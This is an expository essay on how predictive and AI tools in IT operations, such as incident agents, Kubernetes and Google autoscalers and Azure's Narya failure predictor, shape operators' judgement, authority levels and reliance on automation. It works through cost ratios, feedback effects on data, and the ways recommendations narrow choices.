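# Human Oversight of Automated Infrastructure Decisions: How Predictive Tools Shape the Autonomy of System Administrators

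## What do system administrators decide, and what do predictive tools do for them?

System administrators keep servers, networks and databases running, along with the cloud services that many companies rent instead of owning machines. They monitor measurements from live systems, respond to failures, and decide which changes to make. Their job titles include on-call engineer, site reliability engineer and security analyst, and the word *operator* covers anyone who runs live systems and may change them. Many operators work in an operations centre, the team and workplace that handles alerts and responds to failures. Software now does part of the monitoring and makes some of the decisions. The industry calls this AIOps, the use of statistical or machine-learning models to detect, diagnose or repair faults in IT systems. Operators receive recommendations, which are proposed diagnoses, rankings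 or actions that they may accept, change or reject.

In a demonstration of a typical incident by AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, an alarm fires because a service is returning too many 5xx errors, which mean a server has failed to answer a request. AWS's DevOps Agent, an automated investigator, tests several explanations and within four minutes concludes that, since a recent code deployment, the service has been sending its database more writes than the database will accept. The agent posts this to the team's chat channel, names the change responsible, and suggests two remedies. The team can give the database capacity that grows with demand, or it can roll back the deployment to the previous version of the code.

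AWS staged this incident to show its product, so the diagnosis is right. In a live incident, the engineer would not know that, and customers would keep seeing errors while the engineer decided what to do. Extra capacity should stop the errors, but it leaves the new code in place. A rollback removes the cause if the diagnosis is correct and otherwise wastes minutes. *AI in SRE*, an account of site reliability engineering at Google by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, points out that when dozens of changes have gone out in quick succession, a rollback to the last good version may also remove bug fixes and security patches released in between.

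Such incidents also occur outside demonstrations. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an engineer who got a message at 10pm that roughly 44 tests on a new service had stopped running. He asked Claude, the company's language model, which traced the problem to a feature flag (a switch that turns a piece of code on or off without a new release) that had gone live that morning, and reported that reverting it would be safe. He asked his colleague to revert it, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the error rate was back to normal. By his account, this would once have taken him an hour. Anthropic, which sells Claude, chose to publish this success, and the account does not explain how the engineer satisfied himself that the revert was safe.

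### The decisions, and the loop that carries them out

Operators make some decisions before anything breaks. In capacity planning, they decide how much computing power, memory and database throughput to provide, since too little causes errors at busy times and too much wastes money. In placement, they decide which machine, data centre or region should run each program. Once an alarm goes off, they triage alerts by working out which warnings matter, which stem from the same fault, and who should deal with them. They also diagnose why the fault arose and decide how to stop the harm, which is called mitigation. At every stage, change approval requires someone to agree before a new version, a new setting or a repair reaches the live system.

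Administrators can mitigate a problem without having diagnosed it, and the distinction matters when a tool offers both a diagnosis and a mitigation in one message. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on these tools, gives the example of a payment service whose latest release keeps objects in memory without limit. The memory fills up and the program has to pause to clear it. Payments slow down, the checkout software sends its requests again, and the added traffic slows everything further until the service misses its promised response time. The alert shows only the slowness. Restarting the service may help for a while, but the fault remains. Rolling back the release removes the fault, though recovery is complete only when response times and the queues behind the service return to acceptable levels. Restarting first and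 diagnosing later may be sensible, as long as nobody assumes the restart has fixed the fault.

Operators seldom carry out such decisions machine by machine. Orchestration software places, scales, restarts and moves programs so that the running system matches a declared target. In Kubernetes, a widely used open-source example, an operator might declare that six copies of version 41 of the payment service should run. A program called a controller continuously compares this target with what is running. If it finds only four copies, it starts two more, then changes nothing further until the running system again differs from the target. A scheduler picks a machine for each new copy. An autoscaler may raise or lower the target of six as load changes, and in some systems it uses a forecast to do so.

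An operator who approves a rollback changes one line, from version 41 to version 40, and the loop then replaces every copy of the software, even if the change was a mistake. The loop also undoes repairs made outside it. If an engineer stops a faulty copy by hand, a new one soon starts with the same fault. Administrators therefore exercise judgement at only a few points, mainly when they set the target, set the limits within which the autoscaler may move it, or change either one under pressure. Predictive tools now make recommendations at these points.

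### Where automation enters, and how far it may go

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work that people and machines share into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. Parasuraman and colleagues argue for deciding stage by stage because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

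Google has separate tools for each stage. In the gathering stage, AI Alert intercepts an alert before it reaches a person, spends about two minutes querying monitoring data, logs, records of recent changes and maps of service dependencies, and attaches its findings with links to the sources. In the analysis stage, Incident Hypothesis gives the on-call engineer a single credible lead on the cause and steps for checking it. An agent named AI Operator chooses the mitigation, and another program carries it out after a trial run and a set of safety checks.

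Help with the early stages alone can be useful. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that in a randomised test at Google, the average time to mitigate incidents was 10% lower with Incident Hypothesis than without it. They give neither the number of incidents nor a margin of error, but the test is better designed than most in this field. Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* (2026) describes a single case in which the company's AI investigator identified a faulty database query in 8 minutes, while the on-call team, working in parallel, took 28. We cannot tell from one incident selected by a vendor how often this happens. However, the team spent most of its time establishing whether its own deployment was the cause, which is the kind of searching and matching that a machine can do in parallel.

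The four stages describe where a tool takes part, but not how much it may do without approval. Zhao and colleagues measure this with five authority levels, based on the strongest thing a system does without a new human decision.

| Level | What the tool may do | What stays with the human | IT example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, offline analytic | Score, classify or rank the data it receives | Interpreting the output and acting on it | A model that gives each server's log an anomaly score |
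| L1, copilot | Retrieve, summarise, explain and recommend | Selecting the evidence and carrying out every action | An assistant that summarises an incident and suggests a cause |
| L2, read-only investigator | Choose and run its own queries, one after another, without changing anything | Approving the conclusions and every change | An agent that follows a slow request from service to service |
| L3, supervised operator | Prepare a bounded action, and execute it after explicit approval | Authorising the action | A tool that stages a rollback and waits for an engineer's consent |
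| L4, bounded closed loop | Detect, investigate and execute reversible actions within a policy that approves them in advance | Writing the policy and reviewing exceptions | A controller that moves programs off a failing machine |

L4 depends on the action envelope, the fixed set of actions, targets and limits within which the tool may act alone. Deciding which actions belong in it and what approval the others should need is a large question in its own right.

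In the AWS demonstration and the 10pm episode the tools worked at L2, since they ran their own investigations and people made the changes. Commercial products have gone further. A mitigation plan from AWS's agent already contains the actions to take, a way to validate that they worked and the steps for reverting them, according to AWS. In August 2026 Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* tested a feature that lets the agent carry out such a plan itself. The operator had to approve every write operation each time, and the agent's permissions during execution covered only the approved operations. That is L3 in all but name. Google's AI Operator works in a similar way for critical operations, where an engineer must accept the proposed mitigation, but it executes mitigations for minor incidents alone. (Google numbers its own levels differently, so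 its "L2" and "L3" correspond roughly to L3 and L4 above.)

A system's authority to act is separate from its ability to diagnose problems. A controller that restarts a crashed program needs no diagnostic ability, yet it acts on the live system without asking anyone, and operators have accepted such controllers for years. A language model that writes a subtle and well-sourced account of an outage may have no power to change anything. Zhao and colleagues therefore rate systems by what they did during evaluation, regardless of what their designers intended. One system in their audit generates scripts that could in principle run on production servers, but it counts as L1 because its evaluation tested only whether the scripts worked.

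### What the published systems have shown

The audit covers 22 systems built on language models. Fourteen are at L1, six at L2, none at L3 and two at L4. Both L4 systems work in mitigation, within narrow limits.

The evidence for the two L4 systems is rather thin. Nissist works from an organisation's troubleshooting guides, executes the steps its software supports and hands the rest to on-call engineers. It was evaluated in a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents, which did not analyse rollback. STRATUS, a group of cooperating agents, can undo its own changes. It is guaranteed not to leave the system worse than before, provided that nothing else is changing the system at the same time, the undo operation restores the earlier state, and the risk of each step is bounded. It was evaluated in interactive test environments, where evaluators can ensure that these conditions hold.

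Neither has what the survey calls E4 evidence, a controlled comparison in production that measures both recovery and adverse effects. Twelve of the 22 have evidence from deployment or user studies, but it mostly concerns advice and investigation, and it shows that people use a tool, not that outages got shorter. In the wider literature, Zhao and colleagues find one E4 result, for Narya, an older system that predicts failures and acts in advance to protect virtual machines, choosing from a small fixed set of actions. They explain that evidence is scarcer for tools with more authority because testing an action on a live system exposes that system to the errors being measured.

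The count of two out of 22 covers published research systems, so it is not an estimate of how many companies let tools act on their systems. The survey draws on papers and preprints from a search that ended in August 2026, and it excludes claims that appear only in marketing. Some of the audited systems ran inside large firms, but the audit does not cover products such as AWS's. Many of the systems date from 2024 or 2025 and used the models of that time, so the counts are also weak evidence of what current models could do with more authority.

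The empty row at L3, where a human explicitly approves a specific action, is perhaps the most awkward finding for anyone interested in human control. Vendors now offer this arrangement and cautious organisations prefer it, but the audited research includes no evaluation of a system under it. Some accounts of it do exist. For example, *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso, 2026) walks through an incident with a human in the loop from the first alert to the written review, but the incident is simulated and the narrator works for the company that makes the tool.

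### Operator autonomy, and the ways of relying wrongly

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) places risks to human autonomy among the systemic risks of general-purpose AI. A narrower definition is enough for one operator handling one incident. Operators have autonomy when they are really able to see the options, judge them by their own reasoning, and act on that judgement. They can lose any one of these abilities and keep the others.

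Predictive tools can affect which options an administrator sees. AWS's agent listed two remedies, but the team might also have disabled one feature, limited the traffic of one heavy client, or waited a few minutes to learn more. An operator who looks no further than the agent's message won't consider these other options.

Judging a tool's recommendation takes evidence, time and knowledge. In the 10pm episode, a person checking the claim that a revert was safe would need to know what else depended on the flag. Links to source records help, but Zhao and colleagues warn that an expert may accept a recommendation because the records it cites look familiar, even when the way the tool collected them left out contrary evidence. Knowledge also comes from practice. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, asks what an engineer learns from approving a rollback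 that the model suggested and seeing it work. He doesn't answer, and is plainly worried that there may be no good answer.

An operator who disagrees with a tool needs permission to act differently and a manual route that still works, available before the tool has finished. Rejecting or reversing what a tool proposed or did is called an override. Google has built emergency controls that let its engineers pause all agent actions in progress, block new ones, or withdraw the agents' permission to act without approval.

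Giving a tool more authority does not always leave the administrator with less autonomy. An L4 controller that restarts crashed programs takes very little autonomy from the operator if it works within limits that the operator wrote and can change. An L1 assistant can determine how an entire incident is handled if an exhausted engineer accepts its only hypothesis without opening a log.

That engineer may be showing automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a tool's output and discount evidence against it. It leads to two kinds of error. One is the commission error, which means following a tool's wrong advice, and Palcuie describes a recurring situation that invites it. The servers that run Claude cache intermediate results from each prompt so that they don't have to process the whole prompt again for every new word. When the cache fails, they have to redo that work, and the graphs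 show requests roughly doubling at the moment the errors begin. Whenever Palcuie has asked Claude about such a graph, it has answered that demand rose and that the team should add servers. He has corrected it six or seven times. The remedy is to repair the cache, but he expects that a new member of the team would accept the capacity explanation at once. An engineer who added servers on that advice would be making a commission error and would leave the cache broken.

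Omission errors are harder to notice because the person misses a problem that the tool did not flag. At Anthropic, Claude checks alerts from the company's build and test systems against written criteria and decides whether to wake the on-call engineer or leave the matter until morning. One sample rule the company gives is to page someone if the error rate exceeds 2% for more than five minutes outside a known deployment window. If a fault held the rate at 1.5% all night, the sleeping engineer would miss it, but the rule would be to blame because the engineer had no evidence to weigh. If the same engineer opened the dashboard the next morning, saw an unusual line and dismissed it because no page had come, the engineer could have avoided that error.

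Engineers settle on wrong explanations even without predictive tools. AWS, which sells a remedy for this habit, describes an engineer who forms a theory, finds one piece of supporting evidence and stops looking. Few people who have been on call would dispute that description. A tool's recommendation changes where the first theory comes from, and possibly how many engineers on the same team start from the same one.

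The opposite failure is under-reliance, which means rejecting or neglecting correct advice. The human-factors literature also calls it disuse. On New Year's Eve, Palcuie asked Claude to look into a rise in server errors. Claude found that about 200 accounts were each sending requests with exactly 22 images and that about 4,000 accounts had the same sign-up pattern, and it identified the activity as fraud. Palcuie says he would otherwise have filed the errors as an ordinary bug and would not have called in the team that handles account abuse. Had he dismissed the finding, no alarm would have recorded the resulting harm.

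It can be difficult to tell under-reliance from prudence. Google's engineers write that a tool's proven precision must overcome "human hesitancy" before it may act without approval. Whether that hesitancy is a fault depends on how often the tool is right in similar cases, which the operator rarely knows. Claude was right about the fraud but wrong about the cache when it diagnosed a capacity problem, so an engineer would have made a mistake by either always accepting its answers or always dismissing them.

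## How does a forecast become a change to a running system?

Many recommendations to operators are a single number, such as how much memory a program should have. In Kubernetes, whoever deploys a program gives each container (the package it runs in) a request, which is the amount of processor time or memory the scheduler sets aside for it on a machine. Usually they also set a limit, which is the most it may use. The system slows a container that reaches its processor limit and kills one that exceeds its memory limit. People rarely know the right numbers in advance, and they ask for too much because a crash hurts them more than waste does. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020), which describes how Google automated these settings, cites an analysis of one Google cluster where average memory utilisation was 50%.

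### From usage history to a new setting

The Vertical Pod Autoscaler, an add-on to Kubernetes, calculates the settings from past use. (A pod is one container, or a few, that Kubernetes starts and stops together.) The official documentation, Kubernetes' *Vertical Pod Autoscaling*, describes three programs that work in turn:

1. A recommender reads current and past use, together with any kills for lack of memory, and computes a target with a lower and an upper bound.
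2. An updater compares the target with what each running pod has. If the gap is large enough, it either evicts the pod, so that Kubernetes starts a replacement, or resizes it in place where the cluster allows that.
3. An admission controller intercepts each new pod and writes the target into it before it starts.

Operators can also run the recommender alone, in which case its figures wait in a status field until someone reads them.

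The documentation describes the target as "optimal resources for typical usage" but gives no formula. *K8s Vertical Pod Autoscaler's Algorithm*, a programmer's notes on the source code, explains how the recommender calculates it. The recommender keeps a histogram of past use in which, by default, a sample loses half its weight every 24 hours. The processor target is the 90th percentile of all samples, and the memory target is the 90th percentile of the peaks over eight days. According to *Vertical Pod Autoscaler*, an unofficial guide, the recommender then adds a 15% safety margin.

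Suppose a program's memory use peaks at 6 GB on most days and at 8 GB every Monday, when it runs the weekly billing. On Monday evening the 8 GB peak carries half of the total weight, and on Wednesday it still carries an eighth. The 90th percentile is therefore 8 GB, and the recommendation with its margin is 9.2 GB. By Thursday the peak's share has fallen to 6%, so the 90th percentile drops to 6 GB and the recommendation to 6.9 GB. If the updater applies that figure, and the limit equals the request, the system will kill the billing run the following Monday. The recommender will raise its figure in response to the kill, but only after the run has failed. An operator who knows about the Monday peak can prevent the failure by setting a minimum of 9 GB, since the autoscaler never recommends less than its minimum.

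Rzadca and colleagues write that the simpler of the two algorithms in Google's Autopilot directly inspired this Kubernetes method. Autopilot limits the processor time and memory that programs can use on Google's own clusters. It measures each program's use every second, condenses the measurements into five-minute summaries, and halves the weight of old data every 12 hours for processor time and every 48 hours for memory. The statistic it uses depends on what a shortage would do. For processor time, it uses the average for batch jobs, which have no strict deadline, and the 90th or 95th percentile for jobs that answer users' requests. For memory, Autopilot uses the 98th percentile if a job tolerates few kills and the highest recent peak if the job tolerates almost none. It adds a margin of 10–15% and applies the highest recommendation of the past hour to keep the limit steady.

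A percentile depends on how the measurements are weighted. If a program handles 1 unit of work per minute for nine minutes and 10 units in the tenth, the 90th percentile by time is 1, although more than half of the work arrives in the tenth minute. Autopilot weights each measurement by its load, which gives 10.

For each possible limit, the other algorithm counts the past samples above and below it, multiplies each count by a weight, and adds a penalty for changing the limit. It then picks the limit with the lowest total. It does this with many models, which differ in how quickly they discount old data and how much margin they add, and for each job it uses the model that would have done best so far. Google's engineers tune the weights by hand and by simulation. They describe the weights as roughly the dollars lost when users get slow service relative to the dollars spent on machines.

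Autopilot saved a lot of memory. In a sample of 20,000 jobs, those with manual limits left an average of 46% or 60% of their memory idle, depending on how strictly the system enforced the limit. Jobs using Autopilot's percentile algorithm left 31% idle, and those using its cost-based algorithm left 23%. Google did not choose at random which jobs moved to Autopilot, because moving a large production job needed its owner's consent, so part of the gap may reflect which jobs switched. A before-and-after comparison of 500 jobs that moved in the same month partly avoids this problem. Their idle memory fell from 75% to 20%. The number of days on which a job lost at least one task to a memory shortage, added up across all 500 jobs, fell from 348 in the month before the move to 48 in the month after. The 500 include only successful moves, though Rzadca and colleagues write that most moves succeeded.

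The cost-based algorithm caused more kills than the percentile algorithm, 0.013 per task per day against 0.002, but fewer days on which a job lost a serious share of its tasks. Rzadca and colleagues intended this trade-off. Many Google jobs run as dozens of interchangeable copies and can spare one, so the memory saved is worth an occasional kill.

By 2020 Autopilot managed over 48% of the resources Google's jobs used. In *Take it to the Limit*, Bashir, Deng and colleagues (2021) forecast the combined peak usage of all the programs on a machine. Because those programs seldom peak together, Google could promise them more processor time in total than the machine had, which raised usable capacity by 10–16%. Google Cloud's *Vertical Pod autoscaling* describes a related tool now available to outside customers, a recommender that Google built separately from the open-source one and turns on by default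 in some of the clusters it rents out.

### The cost ratio inside a recommendation

Choosing a percentile means deciding how bad a shortage is compared with waste. Operations researchers have a standard formula for this choice, which they usually explain with a newsvendor who must order papers before knowing how many will sell. Let Cu be the cost of being one gigabyte short and Co the cost of having one gigabyte too many. Start from a low setting and add memory a little at a time. The extra memory saves Cu per gigabyte whenever demand exceeds the current setting, and costs Co per gigabyte whenever it does not. Adding more is therefore worthwhile as long as

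Cu × P(demand > setting) > Co × P(demand ≤ setting).

The two sides become equal when P(demand ≤ setting) = Cu/(Cu+Co), so the best setting is that quantile of forecast demand.

Suppose a program's demand is normally distributed with a mean of 8 GB and a standard deviation of 1 GB. Every row below uses this forecast, and only the cost ratio changes.

| Cost of a shortage against cost of waste | Quantile | Best setting |
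|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 90% | 9.3 GB |
| 20 to 1 | 95.2% | 9.7 GB |
| 49 to 1 | 98% | 10.1 GB |
| 200 to 1 | 99.5% | 10.6 GB |

The formula can also be used to find the ratio that a recommendation implies. For this program, the Kubernetes defaults give 9.3 GB plus 15%, or about 10.7 GB, which would be the best setting if a shortage were about 265 times as bad as waste. If the standard deviation were 2 GB, the same defaults would give 12.1 GB and imply a ratio of only about 50 to 1. The more erratic program gets less protection, for reasons unrelated to its users. Nobody at Kubernetes chose these ratios, which follow from a percentile and a margin that the operator may never have looked at.

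Suppose the tool recommends 9.7 GB, but an administrator knows that the company launches a product tomorrow. She may accept every figure in the forecast and still prefer 10.6 GB, because she thinks an outage on launch day would cost ten times as much as on an ordinary day. More data about past demand would not settle this disagreement, because it is about costs. If she also expects the launch to bring more traffic, she disputes the forecast as well, and should raise its average before applying any ratio to it.

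Her extra 0.9 GB for a day is negligible, but the same caution applied to every program every day leaves a lot of memory idle. In the Google sample, the 10,000 jobs with manual limits together left more than 12,000 machines' worth of memory unused. An operator who overrides a recommendation for a good reason and then forgets to remove the override adds to that waste.

The formula assumes that a shortage of two gigabytes costs twice as much as a shortage of one. This is reasonable for processor time, where a bigger shortage means a longer delay, but less so for memory, where the system kills the program however small the shortage. Using a fixed cost per kill changes the calculation, but the answer still depends on how that cost compares with the price of memory. Autopilot's cost-based algorithm also departs from the formula, since it counts how often use exceeds the limit, regardless of the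 amount. In both cases, someone had to write the two costs down, so an operator can ask to see them and argue about them.

### Predicting failures and acting before they happen

A forecast of memory use can be checked against actual use the next day. A forecast of failure is harder to check, because the right response prevents the failure. Narya, the only system for which Zhao and colleagues found a controlled production result, handles this problem more carefully than most.

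Narya protects virtual machines on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that a customer rents, and several of them share one physical host. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes a host that Azure's software gave a 70% chance of failing. Nobody acted on the prediction, and the host crashed 31 hours later, taking 17 virtual machines offline. More than an hour passed before Azure recreated them elsewhere. A later diagnosis pointed to the disk.

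Narya predicts whether a host will fail within the next seven days in a way that customers would notice. Microsoft's engineers chose seven days because measurements taken earlier than that looked much the same for hosts that later failed as for healthy ones. Narya uses 51 handwritten rules, such as one that flags a host if its processor reports an internal error twice in 30 days. It also uses a machine-learning model that draws on more than 100 streams of measurements and gives a median warning of 2.4 days. Overall, about 79% of the flags are correct, meaning that the host fails from the suspected fault or a diagnosis later confirms it. Narya catches about half of the failures it is designed to predict.

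Once it has flagged a host, Narya picks one of a few prepared plans. A plan combines steps such as these:

- steering new virtual machines away from the host, or blocking them altogether;
- moving running virtual machines to a healthy host, with only a brief pause for the customer;
- reloading the host's operating system while preserving the virtual machines on it;
- disconnecting the virtual machines and restarting them elsewhere;
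- taking the host out of service for diagnosis.

The list of options also includes doing nothing, which serves as the baseline for the others.

Azure used to apply one fixed plan to every host that it expected to fail. Levy and colleagues object that this gave Azure no way to learn what a different plan would have done. Narya therefore tests different plans on live hosts. It assigns each host a plan through a calculation on the host's identifier and the experiment's name, so the choice is effectively random but stays the same if Narya flags the host again. Over the next 10 to 30 days, Narya counts interruptions to the host's virtual machines, including any it has moved elsewhere. When a statistical test shows that one plan causes fewer interruptions, Azure adopts it for all such hosts. Some experiments instead use a bandit algorithm, which assigns more and more hosts to the plan that seems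 to work best while still trying the others on a small share.

The experiments' results sometimes differed from what the engineers expected. For a disk error after which 85% of hosts had failed within a week, the engineers thought that moving the virtual machines away would help a great deal. At first they saw no significant effect, because many disks were already too damaged for the move to work. A benefit emerged after a few months, mostly because Narya had stopped placing new virtual machines on the bad hosts. In a later experiment on the same error, they tried reloading the operating system, which had worked in a few offline tests. It failed on all 51 hosts where Narya tried it.

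Levy and colleagues report that after 15 months in production, Narya had cut interruptions by 26% compared with the old fixed plans, and that choosing the best plan every time would have cut them by 35%. These figures are estimates for March 2020 and cover only interruptions from the hardware faults that Narya targets. From January to August 2020, the monthly reduction ranged from roughly 20% to 40%.

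This measurement was possible because there were few actions to compare. Each experiment had only two or three plans, so hundreds or thousands of hosts could go through each one, and the interruptions under each plan could be counted and compared. If engineers or software could improvise a new repair for every host, each repair would have a sample of one. Even with so few options, experiments took 12 to 140 days to reach a result, and two never did. Another advantage is that the plans do not depend on knowing the cause. *Deoxys* (2024), which applies causal inference to the choice between actions such as rebooting a host and redeploying what runs on it, also works without a known root cause, because finding one can take hours or days and customers cannot wait that long.

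Microsoft has since built a larger system on top of Narya. Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues report in *Azure's shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* that it reduced reboots by over 36%, but their post is a company announcement and gives no baseline or period. The new system also asks customers to redeploy a virtual machine when Azure cannot move it by itself, with a deadline up to a week away. Redeploying disrupts the customer's work, and the customer never finds out whether the old host would have failed.

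### What accepted recommendations do to the data

Suppose Narya flagged 100 hosts, 79 of which were going to fail, and moved every virtual machine off them in time. The records would show 100 warnings and no interruptions. An engineer who judged the warnings by what followed would conclude they were all false alarms. A model trained on those records would learn that the warning signs are harmless and stop flagging such hosts, and the failures would return.

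Diagnosis after the fact solves part of the problem. If technicians find a damaged disk in a host that Narya took out of service, Levy and colleagues count the prediction as correct. But the disk might have lasted another month, so the finding doesn't prove that customers would have suffered within the week. Only the hosts that Narya deliberately leaves alone can show how many failures would have happened across the group, and even they can't show whether a particular host would have failed.

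These experiments can harm customers, because when Narya does nothing about a host that it expects to fail, the people renting virtual machines on it may lose them. Levy and colleagues do not discuss whether those customers knew about the experiments. The best defence of the experiments is that nobody knew beforehand which plan was better, and the failed reload on 51 hosts shows how wrong a confident guess can be. The bandit algorithm reduces the harm by assigning fewer hosts to the plans that are doing badly. Levy and colleagues estimate that it would have led to 14% fewer interruptions than the plain experiments over two months. It must still try the alternatives on some hosts, and they found that 5–10% worked best. When they simulated the disk-error experiment without safeguards such as this minimum, the algorithm sometimes settled on reloading the operating system, the worst of the plans.

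Even the comparison with the old plans can mislead. In July 2020 Narya's apparent advantage over the old plan jumped because a firmware change had made one rule flag many healthy hosts, and the old plan would have handled these false alarms badly. By then the old plan existed only as a calculation, which nobody had been maintaining. Levy and colleagues concede that they would probably have fixed the plan if it had still been in use, and they report a corrected figure.

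Autoscalers have a milder version of the problem. At the end of a day, Autopilot can use a program's recorded memory use to calculate how well any other limit would have worked, whereas Narya needs experiments to evaluate the options it didn't choose. But if the system kills a program for exceeding an 8 GB limit, the records cannot show whether it would have needed 9 GB or 12 GB. Rzadca and colleagues point out that users may also give up on a slow service, which reduces its measured load. A shortage can then look like a drop in demand, and the next forecast will be lower.

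When an operator accepts every recommendation, the records show only the results of the tool's own choices, so nobody can tell whether another choice would have been better. Azure's old fixed plan had the same problem. Occasional overrides do not solve it, because operators override the cases that look unusual to them, and those cases differ from the rest. Narya gets evidence for comparing choices by making them at random.

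### Diagnosis in prose

A language model that diagnoses an outage gives the operator a cause, some evidence and usually a remedy, but nothing equivalent to a forecast's 90th percentile. When AWS's agent proposed either more database capacity or a rollback, choosing between them required a probability that the diagnosis was right and an estimate of the consequences of each remedy if the diagnosis was wrong. A 70% chance that the latest release caused the outage justifies an immediate rollback if the release only changed the colour of a button, but may not if it also closed a security hole.

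Zhao and colleagues want such tools to produce a record that separates observed facts, each with a source and a time, from inferences with a stated uncertainty, and from further checks that could distinguish between rival explanations. That would give the operator something like the forecast half of an autoscaler's calculation. The operator would still have to supply the costs, and might not notice that the proposed remedy already assumes some. The model could produce a cost ratio if asked, but the number would not be based on a series of comparable cases, whereas Narya's choice of plan is based on experiments.

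The feedback problem is also worse for explanations than for numbers. Zhao and colleagues note that an action during an incident changes the evidence available afterwards. If a tool identifies the latest release as the reason a service is running out of memory, and the team rolls it back, the rollback also restarts every copy of the program, which clears its memory. The service recovers whether or not the release was at fault. The incident report will probably record the diagnosis as correct, and a tool that later searches for similar past incidents will find that report and cite it.

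Prose can also include information that an autoscaler cannot use. The administrator knows about tomorrow's launch, which is not in the history of memory use but is probably in the team's calendar and chat. A language model with access to the calendar and chat could mention the launch next to the recommended 9.7 GB. She would still have to decide how much worse an outage would be on that day.

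## How can a recommendation narrow an operator's choices?

An administrator who knows about tomorrow's launch is free to refuse the recommended 9.7 GB and ask for more memory. That freedom is less useful if the recommendation is at the bottom of a long list, if she must fill in a form to refuse it, or if she has not worked on the service for a year. A tool can narrow an operator's choices in at least seven ways without taking away any of her authority. Some limit what she sees, some make it harder to refuse, and some leave her less able to judge the advice.

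### The first cause named

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first estimate or explanation encountered, even when there is good reason to leave it. During an incident, it affects which evidence an engineer looks for. Suppose a service starts failing at 14:05, five minutes after a release, and the tool names the release as the likely cause. The engineer reads the code changes and finds one that looks suspicious, as she would in most large releases. She never opens the page showing that one of the service's security certificates expired at 14:04. Her checks were reasonable, but they all concerned the release.

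*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) describes this effect among safety engineers, who look for hazards in products such as robots before anyone uses them. Engineers who start from an AI draft readily find more hazards of the kinds it lists but have trouble thinking of other kinds. They also tend to spend more time checking the draft than searching beyond it, because checking has an end and shows progress. Siddique estimates that checking takes 60–70% of that time, but this was not measured.

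People get stuck on one explanation even when no tool is involved. In *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management* (Surfing Complexity, 2026), the engineer Lorin Hochstein calls this fixation and notes that AI coding tools do it too, sometimes pursuing an unproductive approach until a human redirects them. He expects future tools to fixate less, but doubts that any single agent will ever escape the problem. To guard against it, he suggests having several responders who start from different perspectives, or at least one colleague who asks how the team knows that the cause isn't something else.

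That defence weakens if all the responders consult the same model. Claude gave Palcuie the same wrong answer about the cache every time, so five engineers who asked it separately might well have all reached the same wrong conclusion. Palcuie has a partial remedy for a similar case. When he asks Claude what changed just before an incident, it tends to give a root cause, but he treats the answer as a few possible causes that he still has to investigate.

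### The order of the queue

Suppose a security team receives 400 alerts in a shift and has time to open 60. If a tool sorts the alerts by estimated risk, the order determines which 60 a person judges. An analyst who examines each of those carefully has still made no decision about the other 340. She could scroll down, but she has no way of knowing how far down the list the real threats go.

Ranking still helps her a great deal. If she opened 60 alerts at random, she would find about 15% of the real attacks. A tool that puts 80% of them in the top 60 lets her find more than five times as many. However, the 20% she misses are the kinds of attack that the tool scores low, so the same kinds will be at the bottom again tomorrow. Opening a few low-ranked alerts at random each shift would show her what the tool tends to miss.

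False leads near the top of a list also take time to rule out. Drawing on 15 years of managing large systems and severe outages, Redick (2026) writes in *Human Factors in the Age of AI Ops* that he has often seen teams waste minutes chasing false positives. A short list does not solve the problem either. Google's Incident Hypothesis offers a single lead, which is easy to check, but the engineer must think of every alternative herself.

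### The alert that never appears

A tool can narrow an operator's choices by hiding an alert without her knowledge, because, unlike visible advice, she has no chance to reject that decision. Suppose a nightly backup slows a database at 2am and wakes an engineer each time, so a tool learns to suppress the alert. If a failing disk later causes the same symptoms at the same hour, the tool hides that alert too, and the engineer never gets to decide whether to investigate.

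Monitoring automation was difficult before machine learning. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on the people who supervise automated industrial plants, cites experiments showing that even a motivated person cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Plants therefore rely on automatic alarms, and Bainbridge asks who will notice when the alarm system stops working properly.

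She also points out that automatic control can camouflage a fault by correcting for it. An autoscaler can do this without suppressing any alerts. Suppose a new release needs twice as much processor time per request. The autoscaler raises the number of servers from 10 to 20, response times stay normal, and no alarm fires. At the evening peak it reaches its maximum of 30 servers, and the service suddenly slows down. The operator could have rolled back the release calmly earlier in the day, but now has to do it during the slowdown.

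Knaisoma reports that 44% of organisations had suffered an outage linked to suppressed or ignored alerts in the past year, according to a survey of 1,039 respondents published by the vendor NeuBird in April 2026. The survey counts suppressed and ignored alerts together, so it doesn't show how often software was to blame. In the same survey, 78% had at least one incident in which no alert fired. Knaisoma attributes both figures to poor monitoring that predated any AI tool.

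### What it costs to refuse

Many approval screens let an engineer accept a recommendation with one click but require a written reason for refusing it. Suppose that following wrong advice would lengthen an outage by 60 minutes, while refusing right advice would lengthen it by 20. If *p* is the probability that the advice is wrong, refusing is better when

60*p* > 20(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above 25%. Now suppose the engineer must spend 10 minutes writing her reason before she can do anything else. Refusing is then better only when

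60*p* > 20(1 − *p*) + 10,

which means when *p* is above 37.5%. An engineer who thinks there is a 30% chance that the tool is wrong would have refused if the two buttons had been equally easy, and now she accepts. She is not showing automation bias, since accepting has become the sensible choice. Her company may still read the high acceptance rate as a sign that engineers trust the tool. Written reasons are worth having because they show where the tool goes wrong, but engineers could supply them after the incident.

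Disagreement also takes mental effort. Siddique argues that engineers who find a hazard missing from an AI draft start to doubt themselves, because the system has processed far more analyses than they have. Bainbridge adds that operators who disagree with a computer need to trace its reasoning to see how far they agree, which they can do only if a person can follow its method and pace. Agreeing takes work too, and she cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

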